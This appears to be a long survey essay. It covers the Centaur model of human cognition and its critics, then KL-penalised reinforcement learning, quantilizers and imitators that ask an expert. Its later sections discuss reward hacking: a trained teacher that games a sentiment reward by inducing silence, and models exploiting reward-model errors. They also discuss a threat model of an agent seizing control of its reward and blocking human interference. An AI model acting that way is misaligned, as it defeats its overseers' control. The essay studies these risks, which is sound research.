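In the first and easiest test, Centaur was trained on the choices of 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested on those of the other 10 per cent. Its loss of 0.44 means that it typically gave a probability of 64 per cent to the choice the person made, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur predicted better than they did in all but one experiment. However, each specialised model used the same parameters for everyone, and psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately.

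In the training data, people chose spaceships that took them to planets with treasure. The magic-carpet test kept the same underlying problem but changed the wording, so that people chose magic carpets instead. A model that had merely memorised the spaceship texts would have failed, so Centaur's success shows that it can recognise a familiar problem in a new description.

Maggie's farm adds a third option to a task that had two in the training data, but Psych-101 also includes tasks with more than three options, so the new case lies between familiar ones. The specialised model was a weak baseline. It used parameters fitted to the two-option task, and its loss of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 it would get by giving all three options equal probability. Centaur's lead over Llama is therefore better evidence than its lead over the specialised model.

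The logic questions come from the Law School Admission Test. They are the only new kind of problem in the four tests, and the researchers deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data. Centaur did better than Llama, but neither did well. The admission test normally offers five answers to a question, and giving each of them 20 per cent would produce a loss of 1.61. Centaur's predictions were therefore no better than guessing, unless some of the responses were people's estimates of their own scores, which are harder to predict. The data may include such estimates because the original study was about how well people judge their own ability.

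Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also predicted people's behavior well in six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. A smaller version, built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the same human data, predicted behavior well in experiments close to its training but less reliably in unfamiliar ones. Some of Centaur's ability to handle new experiments therefore comes from the larger language model it is built on.

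None of these tests involved a population very different from the one in Psych-101. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is heavily weighted toward people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and that it leaves out experiments that can't be put into words.

### Left to play alone

In all four tests, Centaur predicted one response at a time, with the same person's actual earlier responses as input. So even in an unfamiliar experiment, it soon had some demonstrations to use.

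This makes prediction much easier than acting. Suppose a participant chooses the first of two slot machines 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses the second one 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a program that played by this rule would never switch machines.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back into the text. In one task, the first machine paid out 80 per cent of the time for 50 trials and 20 per cent after that. On average, Centaur switched only weakly to the second machine, and in some runs it chose the same machine to the end. The paper compared Centaur with a simulated learner rather than a group of people, though people normally switch within several trials.

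The researchers also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which it had not been trained on. Participants have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do. A specialised model was better both at predicting people and at behaving like them.

Results on a third task conflict with the original paper. In the *horizon task*, participants get either one or six free choices between two machines. People with six choices explore more at first because they have time to use what they learn. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play this task, it scored an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of choices didn't affect how much Centaur explored and that, unlike people, it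 didn't get better at picking the right machine over the six choices. The two teams used different measures, and a program can match people's average score while playing quite differently, but the disagreement about exploration remains unexplained.

### Taking away the instructions

If Centaur can predict people from their earlier choices, it may not need to know what the experiment is about. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They changed the text in three ways:

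- They deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They deleted everything except the participant's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output J, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two tasks when it was given only a list of choices. Its predictions were best with the original text in every case, so it does make some use of the context.

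Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The test with only the list of choices is good evidence that it can make predictions without them. The test with the order to output J is less convincing, because Centaur is trained to predict what a participant did, and the text showed a participant who was not pressing J every time. A person asked to predict the next choice would ignore the order too. Deleting the instructions also leaves a lot of information in the prompt, since the description of a trial in the garden task mentions planting, rejecting and points.

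Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the effects of the task description and the history of choices more directly. Centaur beat specialised models even without the task description, but on other tasks it did worse than them without the history of choices. Much of its advantage therefore comes from patterns in how one choice follows another, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

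This matters most at the start of a new experiment, when there is no history to read. Researchers face this situation when they want to know how people will respond to a design that nobody has tried.

Centaur's developers did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's findings before Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told the site that four tasks were too few to refute the broader programme but enough to "shift the burden of proof".

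### Human limits that disappear

People can usually remember about seven digits, but Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256. They could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond, according to Kritik Bakis's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a news story from *Science*.

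Centaur can read every digit in its input each time it responds, so nothing in its design makes it forget. It has human limits only to the extent that it has learned them from examples, and those limits may disappear when an experiment goes beyond the examples. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur could predict response times, but they did so by calculating how uncertain its predictions were, since people tend to take longer over uncertain choices. That method can work well even if Centaur gives absurd answers when prompted about its own speed.

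Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that even a model that passed such tests might explain nothing, because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. For example, two clocks can show the same time although one has gears and the other a chip. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) add in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur could probably learn to fit data no human would produce, such as better memory for longer lists, which a theory of memory should rule out.

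They also point out that Centaur and the participants didn't do the same experiments. In a go/no-go task, for example, people respond to some signals and hold back on others, often under time pressure. Centaur is given a written version of the task. Nobody had tested whether people given the written versions would behave as participants did in the original experiments.

In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), Orr, Cranford and colleagues go further and deny that Centaur is a general model at all. They say a model is general only if it performs well on tasks with different structures. Centaur's task is always to read the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and continue it, so by this standard the 160 experiments count as one task with different openings.

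The argument depends on how one describes a task. One could also say a person in any experiment has the single task of turning sensations into movements, yet few would conclude from this that people lack general abilities. But taking part in an experiment does differ from reading about it, which helps explain why Centaur can predict players' choices well and still play badly.

### Using predictions to find a theory

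In their original paper, Binz and colleagues offered an answer to the complaint about explanation. They see Centaur as a tool for finding theories, and they tried it on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each product positively. Some of the experts were more reliable than others.

The researchers first asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the participants' choices. Its explanation was that participants pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal model, which scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, so the formal model had left something unexplained. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formal model didn't. In these, participants had preferred a product with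 fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert.

They therefore replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the two least reliable experts like product B. Counting the experts who like each product gives A one point and B two. Weighting the four experts 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from best to worst, gives A one point and B 0.375. If the second rule makes up 0.7 of the average, A scores 1 and B about 0.86, so the model predicts that people will choose A. The final model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and people can read how it works.

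This shows that a model without a theory can help people find one. But it's a single experiment with two options and four ratings, and the method works only where Centaur predicts well for reasons that belong in a theory. If its predictions relied mainly on a habit of repeating choices, researchers using the method would find that habit instead.

### Predicting how programmers read code

In July 2026, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues tested Centaur on a subject far from its training data in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*. They used nine published studies in which programmers read code and then worked out what it would print, rated how readable it was, or answered other questions about it.

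Centaur's average loss was 1.63, against 1.85 for Llama. It did significantly better in seven of the nine studies, no differently in one and slightly worse in the other. The overall effect was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. Nearly half of the responses were readability ratings from a single study, and the researchers didn't compare Centaur with any specialised model.

They then removed parts of the text to find out where the advantage came from. Without the participant's earlier answers, Centaur's lead over Llama grew from 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Removing either the code or the task description shrank it to 0.13. So in this case Llama depended more on the history of answers, and Centaur made somewhat better use of the task. This is compatible with the earlier criticism, even though that criticism might lead one to expect the opposite, because Lehmen and colleagues compared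 Centaur with Llama, while the critics compared it mainly with specialised models.

Part of Centaur's advantage over Llama came from the format of the answers. Most answers in six of the studies were a single character, and Centaur had learned from Psych-101 to predict short answers. It kept a large lead even when the researchers removed the code, the description and the history all at once.

Three of the studies concerned "atoms of confusion", small patterns of code known to mislead human readers. Centaur beat Llama in one, tied in another and lost in the third, and in all three Llama gained more from seeing the code. People's errors are most systematic in these studies. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that Centaur's training data may not cover the thinking involved. Training on human choices in general may therefore be little help in predicting mistakes specific to one field.

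### Good predictions and bad advice

Centaur's developers want it to make the mistakes people make. One of their tests used a game in which participants predict the moves of either another person or an artificial player with matching statistics. People are good at predicting human players but bad at predicting artificial ones. Centaur predicted human players' moves correctly 64 per cent of the time and artificial players' moves 35 per cent of the time. Binz and colleagues count the low score on artificial players as a success because people also do badly there.

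A model that reproduces human biases is useful for predicting what people will do. A bank that needs to forecast withdrawals should want a model that expects customers to take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. But a customer who asks what she should do gets no help from a prediction that she will take the $100, and if she treats it as advice, it will reinforce a habit she may regret. An adviser that mispredicts the software's moves two times in three would be just as unhelpful to someone playing against software.

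Always choosing Centaur's most likely response would remove some individual slips, as the same method does in chess, but it would not remove the biases that most participants share. The experiment records also don't mark which choices are mistakes.

### What ordinary language models have already learned

Centaur and Llama have the same pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. So comparing them gives a rough idea of how much human-like behaviour comes from that text and how much comes from Centaur's later tuning on people's choices.

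A surprising amount of Centaur's accuracy comes from the text Llama was trained on. Before it was tuned on human choices, Llama had an average loss of 0.58 on new participants, almost as good as the 0.56 of models that psychologists had built for the purpose and fitted to the data. Tuning lowered Llama's loss by 0.14. But a model can predict a biased choice without being biased itself. Llama could see each person's earlier choices and may often have just continued the pattern, which would fit its reliance on earlier answers in the programming studies.

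A model's own choices are better evidence of bias, but the results are mixed. Binz and colleagues note that many language models lack the human tendency to explore uncertain options deliberately, citing research on GPT-3, a model from 2020. They found this tendency in Centaur, which suggests that it came from the later tuning. But when Namazova and colleagues had the models play the task where the better slot machine changes, Llama 3.1 70B matched the simulated learner's pattern of switching machines more closely than Centaur did, although Centaur predicted that learner's choices better. Tuning a model to predict choices can evidently make its own choices less human-like.

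Models can also come close to Centaur without any training on the task. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models information about the structure of the spaceships-and-planets task. Some fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and the differences were not always statistically significant. A human-like result on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned from human choices or thinks as people do.

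These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. That tuning rewards answers that people rate highly, which could strengthen or weaken a bias. The comparisons also focus on Llama 3.1, which was more than two years old by late 2026, so the balance between pretraining and tuning may differ in today's leading models.

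## A language model held close to an imitation of people

Pretraining a language model is behaviour cloning on a huge scale. The state is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and the experts are the people who wrote the text. The result is a *base model*, which continues a document roughly as its author might have. Developers then train the model further by rewarding it for good responses. Many also penalise it for moving away from the base model, or from a lightly tuned version of it, so the anchor policy is an imitation of people.

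### Reward with a penalty

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the usual recipe, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which one a person would prefer. The language model then writes its own responses, and training raises the reward model's score for them minus λ · KL(learner ‖ anchor), the same penalty as in the Diplomacy programs.

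The score usually arrives once, at the end of a response, while the penalty builds up token by token (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If the learner gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the anchor gives it 0.05, that token adds ln(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3 *nats*, to the estimated divergence. The nat is named after the natural logarithm.

Developers use the penalty because reward models make mistakes. A reward model learns from a limited range of text, and according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the penalty keeps the learner near that range. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) describes a model trained to refer to things in pictures so that a second model could identify them. Without the penalty, the model earned more reward late in training, but its references shrank to one or two tokens on average, and it did worse in the final evaluation.

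Even with a perfect reward model, if one response scores slightly higher than all the others, the policy with the highest expected reward gives that response every time. Korbak and colleagues cite studies that found this kind of collapse in translation, summarisation and dialogue. Penalising the learner for moving away from the anchor preserves some of the anchor's variety.

### What the anchor can't rule out

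In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that the penalty is unreliable when the anchor only predicts the people whom developers trust. By trust they mean only that these people would avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. The argument has four steps:

1. In a new situation, an honest predictor can't rule out some actions that the people would never take. It hasn't seen enough to be sure, so it gives them some probability.
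2. A learner trained for reward can make those actions much more likely.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, such as "do whatever earns the most".
4. A good predictor favours simple explanations, so simple behaviours are the hardest for it to rule out.

The learner can come to strongly favor an action even if the anchor gives it only a small probability. Suppose people would never take a certain action, but the anchor gives it a probability of 0.001 because the situation is new. The learner values this action 1 point above every alternative, and λ is 0.1. The action's weight becomes 0.001 × e^10, or about 22, against 0.999 for everything else, so its probability rises to about 0.96. If the anchor had matched people exactly, the action's probability would have stayed at zero.

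Being close to the anchor therefore doesn't mean being close to the people. If the learner simply copies the anchor and takes the action one time in a thousand, the three divergences are:

| Divergence | Value in nats |
|---|---|
| KL(people ‖ anchor) | 0.001 |
| KL(learner ‖ anchor) | 0 |
| KL(learner ‖ people) | infinite |

Training a predictor lowers only KL(people ‖ anchor), which is an average over what people do, so actions they never take barely affect it. Making the action a million times rarer would bring the first number even closer to zero but leave the last one infinite.

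The anchor that Rudner and colleagues designed for robots lets the reward determine what the learner does in unfamiliar states. That works well if the reward is right, but a learner with a flawed reward is free to pursue it in those states, which is what worries Cohen and colleagues.

### A bound that more data hardly changes

Cohen and colleagues make the argument exact by using an ideal predictor called *Solomonoff induction*. It assigns a weight to every computer program that could produce the data. The starting weight halves for every extra bit in the program, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data comes in. Here the data begins with the actions of trusted people.

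Now suppose that something happens for the first time. The theorem concerns any target below the highest value that an agent could expect to achieve from then on. It shows that some policy beats the target while staying close to the predictor. The proof gives a limit on the policy's KL divergence, which in bits is

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ)

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given object. U is the function that scores outcomes, E is the new event, v is the target, and ξ is the probability the predictor gave to everything so far. The constant d covers the small amount of code that searches through plans and applies Bayes' rule. The last term is the hardest to interpret, but a small adjustment to the target can make the product a simple number.

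This limit covers all the agent's remaining actions together. If it were 30 bits, or about 21 nats, an agent that took a million more actions could depart from the predictor by an average of only about 0.00002 nats per action. The formula does not depend on how safely the trusted people behaved.

The proof pairs every rule in the predictor with a twin that behaves identically until E happens and pursues the target from then on. If the twin's program is 30 bits longer, it starts with about a billionth of the original's weight. Because the two make identical predictions until E happens, the data before then doesn't change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, the predictor therefore still gives at least about a billionth of its probability to the twins' behaviour. A learner that adopts this behaviour incurs a total penalty of at most 30 bits.

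In the driving example, E could be the first time the car slides with the brake on, which recordings from dry roads don't cover.

Cohen and Hutter's defence of plain imitation relied on the same extra length. If the odds against a model in which people sometimes become perfect optimisers were a billion to one, an imitator would hardly ever act on that model. Training for reward removes this protection because it raises the probability of any behaviour that the anchor leaves possible and the reward favours.

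An agent in no hurry could also imitate people until something new happened, and save its whole KL allowance for that moment.

More training data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that are still new. The simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month was probably more complicated than the simplest new thing in your second month of life. But simple new events run out extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of the time so far. Their proof uses events of the form "it is now step T". Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a trillion, have very short descriptions, so a simple new event always lies ahead. The agent might have to wait a long time for such an event, but the researchers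 point out that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A policy that earns nearly the maximum reward isn't always harmful, and the theorem would be good news if the reward captured what people want. But Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that can secure the maximum permanently only by taking control of its own reward and preventing people from interfering.

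They would keep the KL penalty, which they do not blame for the problem, and change the anchor to an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. Another common measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a total variation limit of 0.1, a learner could move 10 per cent of its probability to the most rewarding action, even if the anchor were a perfect copy of people who never take it. Any finite limit on KL(learner ‖ people) would prevent that.

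### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model. The learner played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model played the student and also served as the anchor. After each of the student's replies, a small model rated how positive the reply was, and the learner received that rating as a score between 0 and 1. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

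The researchers tried a fixed penalty per token, but couldn't find a strength that worked. Either the learner found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or it never learned anything. They therefore limited the total divergence over the whole conversation, to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student's replies were then empty too, and each scored 0.5 as neutral. Because each reply is scored separately, fifty empty replies earn 25 points, while ten replies of any kind can earn at most 10. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't enforce silence, but it used almost all of its allowance trying to, with moderate success.

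Most of the divergence came at the start. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, another one is likely, so staying silent adds very little divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total divergence allowed, empty turns were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token had halved. They advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

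They also had the language model GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher with less training for reward:

| Comparison | Preferred teacher | Judged "better" | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10 nats | Base model | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model and 20 nats | Base model | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats and 20 nats | 10 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

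Cohen and colleagues argue that the learner was probably more than 10 nats from the writers of the training data, although it was within 10 nats of the anchor, the model that imitates them. If a source produces some kind of conversation with probability p, a policy that always produces it has a divergence of at least ln(1/p) from that source. The divergence can therefore be 10 nats or less only if the source produces such conversations at least one time in e^10, or about 22,000. The researchers find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you."

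This is a reasonable guess, but nobody counted the conversations. The teacher with 10 nats was also silent only part of the time, and a policy that does something only sometimes can have a smaller divergence than one that always does it. Web text contains broken transcripts, so empty turns may be more common in the data than in real classrooms.

The experiment supports most of the argument but not its third step, as the researchers acknowledge. Silence is simple and probably earns the most reward, but its simplicity doesn't come from earning the most reward. A full test would need a learner that plans well enough to pursue reward in general. This experiment trained only one layer, which takes the base model's internal activity as input and changes its predictions. The researchers kept six runs and discarded a seventh that earned much less reward than the others. They say both the base model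 and the training were too weak to confirm the theory directly.

Stronger models could change the result in either direction. A better base model might assign less probability to strange conversations, but a better learner would exploit any that remained possible.

The theorem's predictor is also unlike any real one, since no computer can run Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues reply that it formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone building more careful systems. That is a fair reason for concern, but it doesn't show that a real neural network assigns a billionth of its probability to every twin in the proof. A network's design and training shape its predictions in new situations, and could make such behaviour much more or much less likely.

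### The anchor as a prior belief

Korbak and colleagues view the penalty more favourably. They show that the best policy under it is a Bayesian posterior, with the anchor as the prior and exp(reward/λ) as the strength of the evidence. The action that rose from 0.001 to 0.96 had a reward advantage of 1 with λ = 0.1. That counts as evidence of about 22,000 to 1 in its favour, which should overcome a prior of one in a thousand.

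On this reading, deciding what a model should do is separate from getting it to do so. Someone who wants a model that never swears can take the base model's distribution, remove every response that contains a swear word, and scale up the probabilities of the rest. They can approximate the new distribution through training, or they can generate responses from the base model and discard any that contain swearing, which requires no reinforcement learning.

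This explains why the penalty preserves fluent and varied text, and why Korbak and colleagues credit it, rather than the pursuit of reward, for the method's success. But the update depends on the quality of its evidence. Korbak and colleagues accept that language models can exploit errors in reward models, which learn from people who often disagree. In two studies they cite, pairs of annotators agreed on 68 and 72 per cent of comparisons. The Bayesian reading also gives little guidance on choosing λ, which determines how much the evidence counts.

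So the two papers are compatible. If the reward is wrong, a correct Bayesian update will be confidently wrong as well.

The prior is also ambiguous. A probability of 0.001 could mean that people take the action one time in a thousand, or that there is a one in a thousand chance that they always take it. The formula gives the same result in both cases. But if the learner takes the action, it is doing something people sometimes do in the first case, and almost certainly something they never do in the second.

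### Rare but enormous errors

A penalty for moving away from the base model can fail even when everyone trusts that model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends largely on how often the reward model makes very large errors. If the errors are *light-tailed*, meaning that their probability falls at least exponentially with their size, the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value as the penalty is weakened. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

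Suppose the reward model overrates one in a trillion of the base model's responses by at least a million points. A learner could give such responses one time in a thousand and otherwise copy the base model. Its average reward would rise by at least 1,000 points, while its divergence from the base model would be only about 0.02 nats. If the probability of an error of M points or more were instead e^−M, the same gain from the same strategy would require a divergence of about 1,000 nats.

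Kwa and colleagues tested reward models whose errors seemed to be light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in the real world. Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't need heavy-tailed errors, since it limits the total score to between 0 and 1.

### Quantilizers and Rényi divergence

Both failures are possible because a KL divergence is an average, so a small chance of doing something extraordinary adds little to it. If the anchor gives an action a probability of one in a million, a learner allowed a KL divergence of 1 nat can take that action more than 9 per cent of the time.

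A *quantilizer* instead limits how much more likely any single action can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced her work in *New paper* (2015). She wanted an alternative to agents that maximise a score regardless of side effects, such as a program that makes money on the stock market even if it causes a crash. A quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a share q of the anchor's probability, then picks among them at random, in proportion to their probability under the anchor. With q = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as under the anchor.

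Here is how it compares with a KL penalty on actions from earlier examples:

| Action | Probability under the anchor | With a KL penalty | With a quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early braking, valued 1 above late braking | 10% | 94% (λ = 0.2) | 100% |
| An action people never take, valued 1 above the rest | 0.1% | 96% (λ = 0.1) | 1% |

The quantilizer corrects the driving instructor's habit completely and protects much better against the action that people never take. If harm can't be negative, its average harm is also at most 1/q times the anchor's. Imitation is the case q = 1, and unrestricted maximising has no such guarantee. The forum post *when to use quantilization* reports Taylor's proof that no other method achieves a higher score under the same limit on how much more likely an action can become.

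The guarantee still compares the agent with the anchor, not with people. In Cohen and colleagues' proof, a limit of 30 bits means that no behaviour is more than about a billion times as likely under the policy as under the predictor. A quantilizer that chose a plan for its whole future with q = 0.1 would adopt one of the twins' plans at most about one time in 100 million. If it chose each action separately, the factors of ten would multiply and reach a billion after nine actions.

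*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* treats the KL penalty and the quantilizer as members of one family. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D(π ‖ τ) = ln( Σₐ π(a)^α · τ(a)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. As α grows without limit, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for an action, and a learner penalised for it becomes a quantilizer. Near α = 0, the penalty hardly restrains the learner. For instance, raising an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, and scaling the others down to match, gives a divergence of almost zero near α = 0, 0.37 nats at α = 1, 2.4 at α = 2 and 4.6 in the limit of large α.

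A higher order therefore keeps the learner closer to the anchor, which is a drawback if the anchor is incompetent. In an example from the same post, a person and a program can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the program can't use the person's method, so its imitation of the person rarely solves one. A quantilizer based on that imitation rarely solves one either, unless q is tiny, while a penalty of lower order allows solutions that look nothing like the person's. As with the robot that could copy only a person's failures at stacking blocks, the person may have to work in a way that the machine can imitate.

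### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

Cohen and colleagues describe all leading language models as agents trained for reward with a KL penalty for diverging from a purely predictive base model. Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 vary more, and several weaken or drop the penalty.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training with a penalty for moving away from an anchor model, which the developers periodically replaced with the latest version of the model being trained. Because the anchor moves, the penalty sets no fixed limit on how far the model can move from human text. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the developers still included a penalty but found that different subjects called for different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none could work better in mathematics. One likely reason is that a program can check many mathematical answers, so the reward contains fewer errors for a model to exploit.

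*Olmo 3* (2025) reports leaving out the penalty "as a common practice" to allow larger changes, with no resulting instability or exploitation of the reward. The model that learned to refer to things in pictures gave a conflicting result, but its reward came from another model's interpretation of the text. This suggests that the need for a penalty depends on the reward.

For training on agent tasks, *GLM-5* (2026) replaces the distant anchor with a recent one. Training ignores any token whose probability has changed by more than a set factor since a recent version of the model generated it. This keeps individual updates small, but they can add up. If each round could raise a probability by at most a fifth, an action's probability could still go from 0.001 to above 0.96 in 38 rounds.

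*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the KL divergence differently. The developers first trained specialist models for reward in subjects such as mathematics and coding. They then trained the final model to match more than ten of these specialists by minimising a weighted sum of its KL divergences from them. Because the specialists were trained by reinforcement learning, staying close to them doesn't guarantee staying close to people. GLM-5's developers also finished by training the model to match its own earlier versions, to recover skills it had lost during training. They had used responses written by human experts as examples of style, because models that learn only from model-written text tend to become wordy and formulaic.

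The theorem therefore fits these recipes less well than it fits the standard one. The poorer fit is not reassuring, because a model with a moving anchor, or no anchor, is even freer to optimize a flawed reward. The developers of the leading closed models publish less about their methods, so these examples may not represent how those models are trained.

People also disagree about how much the penalty achieves when developers keep it. The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suggests that limiting each change to a model makes it less likely to adopt a surprising strategy, unless similar strategies have worked for it before. A reply argues that the penalty mostly affects individual sentences, so a model could still write long, natural-sounding paragraphs that lead to the conclusion that it should cheat.

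*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a similar weakness exists in models rewarded when their answer agrees with the majority of their own attempts at a question. Every changed token adds to the penalty, so changing a short final answer adds much less than changing a long chain of reasoning. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer in every attempt, right or wrong, while its reasoning stays close to the anchor's.

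## Imitators that ask the expert instead of guessing

Most imitators can't ask the expert for help once their training ends, so they guess when they don't know what the expert would do. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator that can hand a decision to the expert at any time and does so less and less often.

"Fully General Online Imitation Learning" covers guarantees for an imitator in an environment that never restarts, where the effects of a mistake can be permanent. Earlier theory lets the learner practise in separate episodes and start afresh after each one.

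### The lowest plausible probability

The imitator starts with a list of models of the expert. Each model is a policy that the expert might have, with a weight for how plausible it is. The imitator then repeats four steps:

1. Rank the models by weight and keep the plausible ones. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model above it, where α is a small number set by the designer.
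2. Give each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it.
3. Pick an action with those probabilities, which usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, ask the expert, who then chooses the action.
4. If the expert chose, update the weights by Bayes' rule.

Suppose three models remain, and the car can brake late (A) or early (B):

| State | Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
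|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar junction | A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Familiar junction | B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Strange junction | A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Strange junction | B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The imitator asks the expert with probability 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 at the familiar junction and 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 at the strange one.

The imitator asks when its models disagree, not when the expert is unpredictable. If all three models gave each action a probability of 0.5, it would choose at random and never ask. An ordinary predictor can't distinguish uncertainty about the expert from randomness in the expert's behavior. If the expert really does take an action one time in a thousand, all the plausible models give it a probability of 0.001, and so does this imitator. If he probably never takes it, most of the models give it zero, and the imitator never takes it on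 its own.

Asking also keeps the car's overall behaviour close to the expert's. If model 1 is correct, the car brakes late at the familiar junction with probability 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62, against the expert's 0.6. As long as the correct model stays on the list, the lowest probability any listed model gives an action can't exceed the expert's own. An imitator that asks with probability θ is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as the expert to take any given action, and it never takes an action that the expert never takes.

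### What the rule guarantees

Let w be the starting weight of the correct model. With probability at least 1 − α/w, that model stays on the list forever. The expected sum of the cubed asking probabilities, over all time, is also finite. With |A| possible actions, it is at most

|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

The theorem rules out an asking probability that stays above some fixed level forever, but it doesn't limit the total number of questions. If the asking probability fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, its cubes would add up to about 2.6, and the imitator would still ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

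The most important safety guarantee is that events that would have been unlikely with the expert acting throughout stay unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the correct model stays on the list. The researchers prefer this to a guarantee about average loss because people already keep the worst events extremely rare. A rise from one in a billion to 1 per cent should worry us much more than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, though both add about one percentage point. But the bound on an event's probability is weak, since it shrinks very slowly as the event becomes rarer under the expert.

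They also ran a small simulation in which the expert recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. For each recommendation, she decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and includes each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 that depends on the client. With four features for each of three clients, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A client quits if some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the right one. In each of 20 runs, about 12,300 of the 32,768 steps called for a recommendation. The imitator asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit.

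If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubed probabilities in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would allow vastly more questions than the imitator asked in the simulation. The simulation is better evidence that the imitator can manage with few questions, though only in a very simple world.

All this depends on the correct model being on the original list, which the researchers admit is unrealistic in many settings. The designer also has to set α well below w without knowing w, and the researchers have no general advice on how to do that. The guarantees about events also assume that the world and the expert respond to an action the same way whoever chose it. A client who leaves on learning that a program picked the restaurant would break that assumption.

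### A stricter anchor

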